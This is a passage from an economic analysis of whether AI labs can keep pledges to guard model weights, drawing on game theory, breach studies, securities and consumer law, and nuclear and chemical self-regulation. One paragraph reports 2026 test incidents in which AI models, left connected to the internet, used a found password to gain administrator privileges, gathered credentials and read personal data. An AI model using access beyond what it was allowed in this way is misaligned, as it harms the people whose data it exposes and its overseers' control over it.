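Better evidence would make the threat of retaliation much more effective. The assessor in the earlier example passes every honest lab and catches half of those that cheat. If that assessor inspected both labs every year and only a failed inspection triggered punishment, a two-year punishment would be long enough to deter cheating, and two honest labs would never be punished.

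The labs could also make a less demanding pledge. Porter found that a cartel may do better if it aims for less than the full monopoly profit, because its members then need fewer and shorter price wars to deter cheating. A less demanding security pledge might likewise reduce the gain from cheating, so that a milder punishment would deter it. But it would also provide weaker protection in the years when everyone kept it.

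The cartel's members have to punish everyone because they can't single out a suspect. Labs will usually know which of them lost its weights, so they could direct some penalties at that lab alone.

### What retaliation could consist of

The threat considered so far is that a lab will lower its own security if its rival does. This threat is believable because a lab whose rival cuts corners gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by keeping its pledge. But carrying it out would expose a second set of weights to thieves and increase the danger to the public. The labs could restore their security later, but they could not recover weights thieves had already copied.

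A lab that cares about public harm will be especially reluctant to retaliate in this way. The labs may also be tempted to forgive, because once a cheat has been caught, both would get more by starting afresh (4 each) than by continuing the punishment (2 each). A lab that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its pledge. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals would allow only limited retaliation, because OpenAI's safeguards would still have to be more protective than the rival's.

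*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) considers penalties that slow down a careless developer. A competitor could report the misconduct to the authorities and the media, or refuse to share knowledge and collaborate. It could also reward careful developers with support, knowledge or staff. In the model, a developer slows its own progress when it punishes or rewards another.

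Punishment can work in this model even when it slows both developers equally and is severe enough to stop them. If the final prize is large, developers that stay safe and punish others then have the advantage over unsafe ones wherever safety is better for the group. But punishment can also suppress risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, a problem that Han and colleagues did not find with rewards.

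Each of these penalties has drawbacks for security pledges. If a lab breaks its pledge, the others could stop warning it about new attacks, but its weights would then be even easier to steal. Excluding it from joint research would be safer for the public, but a leading lab may not depend on its rivals enough to mind. Reporting a proven lapse could hurt the lab much more, but customers and officials would then decide how heavy the penalty was.

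### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of race to test a pledge with a penalty for breaking it. Before each race, two developers decide whether to commit to safe development, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses can be unsafe without any penalty, but one that commits and then cheats loses speed. The penalty comes either from its rival, which also loses some speed by imposing it, or from an outside institution.

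The following results are for races in which unsafe developers were again 1.5 times as fast and rivals did the punishing.

| Risk of disaster for a developer that is always unsafe | Better for the developers as a group | Most successful strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Below about 33%** | Unsafe development | Refuse to commit and be unsafe |
| **About 33% to 78%** | Safe development | At lower risks, commit, stay safe and punish cheats; at higher risks, stay safe without committing |
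| **Above about 78%** | Safe development | Stay safe without committing |

In the lower part of the middle range, a developer could not exploit careful rivals by refusing to commit, because those willing to commit also acted unsafely whenever the other refused. Committing and then cheating brought no advantage either, as long as punishment was efficient. The pledge worked well when punishment reduced the punisher's speed by 0.3 units and the cheat's by 1 unit, but some cheats survived when it slowed both by 1 unit. Penalties from an institution had broadly similar effects, and Han and colleagues concluded that some form of sanction was essential.

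This supports the idea that a voluntary pledge can hold in a prisoner's dilemma if breaking it is penalized. The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 had no such penalty. But a developer in the model always sees whether its rival was safe in the previous round, while a real lab may never learn that its rival has neglected security. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Its case for leaving unsafe developers alone when the risk is low therefore does not apply to stolen weights, which could harm people outside the race.

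### Experiments on repeated games

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; final version 2018) pooled the results of 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. In most versions, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play again, so the chance of another round served as δ. Other versions had only one round. Players saw each other's choices, and each person played several games.

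The survey grouped games by whether δ was high enough for a threat to sustain cooperation, then compared first-round cooperation between the two groups. With the labs' numbers, the dividing line would be δ = 1/3. Under a stricter test, grim trigger must do at least as well as constant cheating against a rival equally likely to use either strategy. With the labs' numbers, this requires δ to be at least 0.6.

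| Players who cooperated in the first round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ too low for any threat to work** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **δ high enough for a threat to work** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **δ high enough to pass the stricter test** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Threats clearly helped, but about half of the players defected even when a threat could have sustained cooperation. The payoff for cooperating alone, S, also affected cooperation, although it does not appear in the retaliation condition. Cooperation in the seventh game reached 86% in one experiment with δ = 0.875 but was no higher than 35% in another with the same δ. On a scale where R = 4 and P = 2, S was about 1.3 in the first experiment and −5 in the second, while T was similar in both. Players were apparently reluctant to start by cooperating when they could lose so much.

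The effect of repetition also depended on experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% would increase cooperation only from 49% to 62% in the first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Labs cannot practice racing each other beforehand, so the first game may better predict their behavior.

A known ending usually reduced cooperation, as the theory predicts. In Dal Bó's experiment, reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people cooperated significantly more when the game ended at random than when they knew which round would be the last. But the survey also mentions a public-goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which people did not contribute more when the ending was random.

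In an assurance game, labs that trust each other do not need threats to keep their pledges. Repetition can still help by letting one lab take the first step and see whether the other follows. Suppose both are cutting corners, T = 3 and δ = 0.9. A lab that keeps its pledge for one period loses 2. If its rival follows, the lab gains 2 in every later period, which is worth 18. The lab should take the first step if there is at least a 1/9 chance, or about 11%, that the rival will follow.

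As with the trust threshold, extra rivals make a first step less likely to succeed if a single careless one can spoil the result. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied a weakest-link game of this kind, and their large groups did not reach the better equilibrium through repetition. Most groups did reach it in the repeated coin-counting experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues. The small number of leading labs should make a first step more promising, but each new developer that catches up is another rival that has to follow.

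## Reputation with customers, staff, investors and government

If a lab breaks its security pledge, customers can leave, staff can resign, investors can sell their shares, and officials can fine the lab or stop buying from it. Unlike a rival that retaliates by lowering its own security, these groups can punish the lab without exposing anyone else's model weights. Their punishments also don't depend on the race continuing, since a court can fine a lab after the race is over.

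### How large the penalty has to be

A lab that cuts corners loses L if outsiders discover the shortfall, which happens with probability q. Its expected loss is therefore qL, whatever its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers T from 5 to 5 − qL and P from 2 to 2 − qL, while R stays at 4 and S at 0.

| Expected penalty (qL) | R | T | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
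| **1.2** | 4 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Assurance game, p* = 80% |
| **1.5** | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Assurance game, p* = 50% |
| **2.5** | 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Keeping is better whatever the rival does |

An expected penalty (qL) of more than 1 outweighs the gain from being the only lab to cheat, and the game becomes an assurance game. Between 1 and 2, the trust threshold is 2 − qL. Above 2, a lab does better by keeping its pledge even if it is certain its rival will cut corners. If the labs are already in an assurance game, with T = 3, any penalty lowers the trust threshold, which is then (2 − qL) / 3. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers it from 67% to 50%.

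Because outsiders can't easily observe a lab's security, the loss L may have to be very large. If they have a 10% chance of discovering a shortfall, L must exceed 10 to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and 20 to make keeping the pledge the better choice whatever the other lab does. By comparison, a lab earns 4 per period when both keep their pledges, but L can still be large enough if customers who leave stay away for years.

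Outsiders may also punish honest labs by mistake. In the earlier example, a well-guarded lab has a 5% chance of a publicly known theft in a given year, and a careless lab has a 20% chance. If customers punish every lab that suffers a theft, only the 15-percentage-point difference discourages cheating, so L must exceed 6.7 rather than 5 to remove the temptation.

The penalty from customers also depends on whether they can switch to a careful lab. Suppose the expected penalty is 2 for a lab that cheats alone but only 1 when both labs cheat, because customers then have no careful alternative. T falls to 3 and P to 1, so a lab still needs a 50% chance that its rival will keep its pledge. A regulator could avoid this gap by fining every careless lab equally.

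### What data breaches have cost other companies

Many laws require companies to disclose data breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the theory behind these laws, which is that companies will improve their security because they fear losing customers after a breach. Economists have tested part of this theory with event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price around the time of some news with the change expected from the wider market's movements. The difference is called the abnormal return.

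Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which outside hackers took personal data from 224 American companies. They measured the share-price reaction to 165 of these attacks and found an average abnormal return of −0.84% over three days. The average was −1.09% for the 118 attacks in which hackers took financial data, such as card numbers, and −0.23% for the other 47, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups was not significant over three days, but was weakly significant over five.

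Companies that lost financial data also grew more slowly. Kamiya and colleagues compared them with similar companies that had not been attacked, from three years before the attack to three years after, and estimated that their annual sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points. This estimate is only weakly significant, and most of the effect came from large companies and retailers.

The companies hit by 21 attacks with known costs lost $24.2 billion in market value. The direct costs of investigations, repairs and legal penalties accounted for about 7% of that loss, and the rest could reflect damage to reputation. But this group includes only attacks followed by a fall in the share price, so it overstates the cost of a typical breach.

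Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, found even smaller effects. The average company lost less than 0.3% around the disclosure of a breach, and within days its returns no longer differed from those of matched companies. Its later revenue, sales growth and profitability didn't differ either. A few catastrophic breaches were exceptions. In a summary for LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, the researchers mentioned Equifax, whose shares fell 18.4% after it reported the theft of data on more than 140 million people.

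The two studies may differ partly because Kamiya and colleagues looked only at hacks by outsiders, while Richardson and colleagues defined a breach more broadly. Both suggest that the usual penalty is small. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon and colleagues, 2016), a RAND survey, found that only 11% of people notified of a breach stopped dealing with the company.

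Executives can therefore have good commercial reasons to accept the risk. Richardson and colleagues quoted Jason Spaltro, Sony's executive director of information security: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." Executives may also suffer less from an attack than shareholders do. Kamiya and colleagues found that after an attack, bonuses made up a smaller share of chief executives' pay, but their total pay did not change significantly. Boards did pay more attention to risk afterwards.

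These figures can only roughly indicate what a lab would lose. Copying model weights takes nothing that belongs to the lab's customers, so they might react as mildly as customers did to attacks in which no financial data was stolen. Investors might react more strongly, because weights are a lab's main asset, but their reaction would mostly reflect the value of the stolen weights, which the payoffs already count as a loss from theft. Event studies of breaches also measure the penalty for being robbed rather than for breaking a pledge, which a lab could do for years without a theft.

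Anthropic's market value was about $2 trillion in November 2026, so a fall of 0.84% would cost its shareholders about $17 billion. Yet a head start that raised the company's value by 1% would outweigh this loss, even if outsiders were certain to discover the shortfall in security.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

The labs' own security incidents in 2026 are closer to the subject, although they involved AI models breaking into other organisations' systems rather than thieves stealing weights. Anthropic described its four cases in the prospectus for its share listing. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, the company blamed a configuration error that had left the models connected to the internet during tests designed by an outside partner. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, collected more credentials and read someone's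 personal information. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* quoted the company's warning that such actions could "adversely affect our reputation and brand".

Any reputational effect is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company listed its shares on 19 November at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion.

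The incidents may still have hurt Anthropic's business. Its revenue might have grown faster without them, and some customers may be waiting for their contracts to end. The obvious test is to compare Anthropic with a similar lab that had no incidents, but OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. Mowshowitz did not list the incidents among his explanations for Anthropic's slower growth that quarter, though he was not trying to measure their effect. The investors who bought at $83 already knew about the incidents, and nobody can observe what they would have paid otherwise.

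Some of the consequences were political. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms that thezvi reprinted, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic and other developers also face a lawsuit from advocacy groups, which accuse them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The suit could be expensive, but it isn't about how well the companies guard their models.

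A lab can lose government business by keeping to a safety policy as well as by breaking one. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company said it might suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The dispute was about limits on use rather than security pledges.

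Staff are better placed than customers to notice a broken security pledge. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi. Even if only a few dozen of them knew about a shortfall, one might report it. But many employees own shares, and exposing the company could reduce their wealth.

Investors have limited power to intervene. Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote through a special share, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. Dissatisfied investors can sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive to raise money. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing.

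### How a reputation forms and why it may fade

A lab may keep a pledge it would like to break because it wants to protect its good reputation. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small doubt about a player's motives can be enough to sustain cooperation, even when both players know which round is the last.

Suppose lab A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and knows when the race will end. It thinks there is a 5% chance that lab B will keep its pledge until it sees A cheat, and a 95% chance that B will always cut corners. If A keeps its pledge in the first round, it loses 2 if B cuts corners, an expected loss of 1.9. If B keeps its pledge too, A can earn 4 per round instead of 2 for most of the race. In a race of more than 20 rounds, a 5% chance of that gain is worth more than 1.9, so A keeps its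 pledge at first.

A will cut corners as soon as it sees B cheat, so even a dishonest B does better by imitating an honest lab until near the end of the game. Kreps and colleagues proved that when one player might be committed to copying the other's last move, the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. They also showed that cooperation for most of the game is possible when players might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating while the other cooperates, as an assurance-type lab does.

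But these players see each other's choices. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that when outsiders see only unreliable evidence of what a player does, the player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be in its interest if everyone knew its motives.

The reasoning starts from a lab that customers trust almost completely. One bad report hardly changes their minds, so the lab can cut corners without much damage to its reputation. If it does this often enough, however, bad reports become more frequent than they would be at an honest lab, and customers eventually realize that the lab is cutting corners.

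The same 5% and 20% chances of a publicly known theft show how slowly this can happen. Suppose customers believe that a lab is either always careful or always careless. The effect of one theft depends on how much they trusted the lab before:

| Customers' confidence before the theft | Confidence after it |
|---|---|
| **99%** | 96% |
| **90%** | 69% |
| **50%** | 20% |

If the lab is careless and thefts from it are discovered at the average rate, customers who start out 99% sure that it is careful will take about 33 years to drop to 50%. An AI race might end long before then. If the assessor from the earlier examples, who catches half of all careless labs on each visit, came once a year, she would expose the lab in two years on average.

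Customers may be less forgiving of a trusted company than this calculation suggests. In a 2006 study that Askell and colleagues cite, Rhee and Haunschild found that carmakers with good reputations lost more market share after recalls than other carmakers did, perhaps because buyers had expected more of them.

The result of Cripps and colleagues applies only to promises a lab would rather break. An assurance-type lab whose rivals are careful has its own reasons to keep its pledge, so its reputation can last. A dilemma-type lab can also keep its reputation if customers never become sure of its motives, for example because its leaders change from time to time. For other labs, outsiders need either better evidence or penalties that do not depend on customers' opinions.

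### When a false promise is illegal

The law can provide such penalties. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead customers about something that matters to them, including security. In 2020 it accused the video-calling company Zoom of claiming for years to offer end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could let Zoom access customers' meetings. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but it had to set up a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years.

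The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek fines if the company violates the resulting order. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for violating a 2011 order by misusing phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for security. A first case therefore adds little to L directly. It mainly raises q through outside assessments and makes a second offence much more expensive.

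A published security pledge could count as a misleading claim if a lab ignored it. But the FTC would have to show that the claim was false, which would be difficult for a promise as vague as "an appropriately secure environment".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with AI more directly. It requires developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Each framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers.

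The penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek them. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The duty to report thefts is also narrow. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a lab could have no duty under this provision to report that a foreign government had stolen its best model.

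SB 53 also lets a lab change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so a lab can promise less to avoid penalties. In his list, Calvin criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considered weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law.

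Investors have stronger legal remedies. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, but for statements made after the listing, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. A warning that hackers might steal a company's models, such as the one CBS News found in Anthropic's prospectus, gives the company some protection, but it could itself be misleading if the company already knew of a theft.

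Investors' claims could be far larger than California's fines. If a false statement about security reduced Anthropic's shares to 10% below the $83 offering price, and all buyers in the offering still held theirs, their claims could total about $8 billion. But because damages under this law depend on the offering price, the shares would have to fall by more than a quarter from the $111.50 at which trading opened before those buyers could claim any loss.

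Specific statements about security carry more legal risk than general ones. After hackers compromised SolarWinds' software in an attack discovered in 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company over its public descriptions of its security. In 2024 a judge allowed the claim about a detailed security statement on SolarWinds' website but dismissed claims about general praise of its security in press releases and blog posts. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so even a specific statement leads to a penalty only if someone pursues the case.

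On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An investor would struggle to prove that he had broken this promise. The prospectus, by contrast, states that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of the model and other intellectual property. Investors could challenge this factual claim in court, so a rival has more reason to believe it. The delay is also evidence that a leading lab has given up some speed for security, although theft would threaten Anthropic's own business and the company might have delayed without any pledge.

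All these laws punish false statements rather than weak security. They make it riskier to break a pledge secretly, but a lab can still withdraw one openly, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy. They could also turn a specific pledge into a costly signal, since a lab planning to cheat would not want to risk large legal claims. The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 were too vague to have this effect, and the Accord has no penalties of its own.

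### Two industries with a shared reputation

Outsiders who cannot tell careful companies from careless ones may punish all of them. Kamiya and colleagues found that when hackers attacked one company, shares in its industry lost an average of 0.37% over three days.

A penalty deters each lab less when the labs share it. Suppose a lab that breaks its security pledge has a 50% chance of being exposed, and the industry loses 6 in total if it is, for an expected loss of 3. If the lab that broke its pledge bears the whole loss, each lab does better by keeping its pledge, whatever its rival does. If the labs split the loss equally, the expected penalty for breaking the pledge falls to 1.5, and keeping it is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If five sixths of the loss falls on the rival, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the labs are still in a prisoner's dilemma.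 But a lab that suffers when its rival breaks a pledge has a reason to help enforce it.

The American chemical and nuclear industries tried to police themselves after disasters damaged their reputations. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the US chemical industry's main trade association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

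| | Responsible Care in its first decade | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Companies in the trade association | All operators of US commercial nuclear plants |
| **Who checked compliance** | Mainly the companies themselves | Visiting teams that included staff from other operators |
| **Who saw the results** | The association received the companies' own reports | The chief executives of all operators heard each plant's rating |
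| **Pressure on poor performers** | The association could expel a member but had not done so for non-compliance | Embarrassment before other executives, insurance, and a regulator that could close the plant |

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used official toxic emissions data from 1987 to 1996 to compare each company with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than other companies. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join to improve their reputation and then do little.

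Later research was more mixed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. One possible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and attracts attention, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Theft of model weights, like an accident, hurts the owner, but it can stay hidden as pollution can.

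Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a detailed study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the country. Rees credited INPO with a large part of the improvement in nuclear safety after 1979. Emergency reactor shutdowns, for example, became much less frequent during the 1980s. However, INPO's effect is hard to isolate because all American operators were members, which left no non-members for comparison, and government regulation became stricter in the same years.

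Rees also showed how much INPO relied on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Pressure from other operators worked best when everyone knew that the regulator could impose harsher penalties. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

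The leading AI labs are few enough to inspect each other's security through a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But they compete much more directly than the nuclear operators did, most of which were local monopolies and lost no customers by sharing what they knew. The labs also lack a regulator that can shut them down for guarding their model weights badly.

The nuclear industry's use of insurance would also be hard to copy. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer required INPO membership, which made leaving INPO expensive. Nolan quoted Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers could still cover smaller losses, such as customers' claims after a theft, and refuse to cover labs that fail a security inspection.
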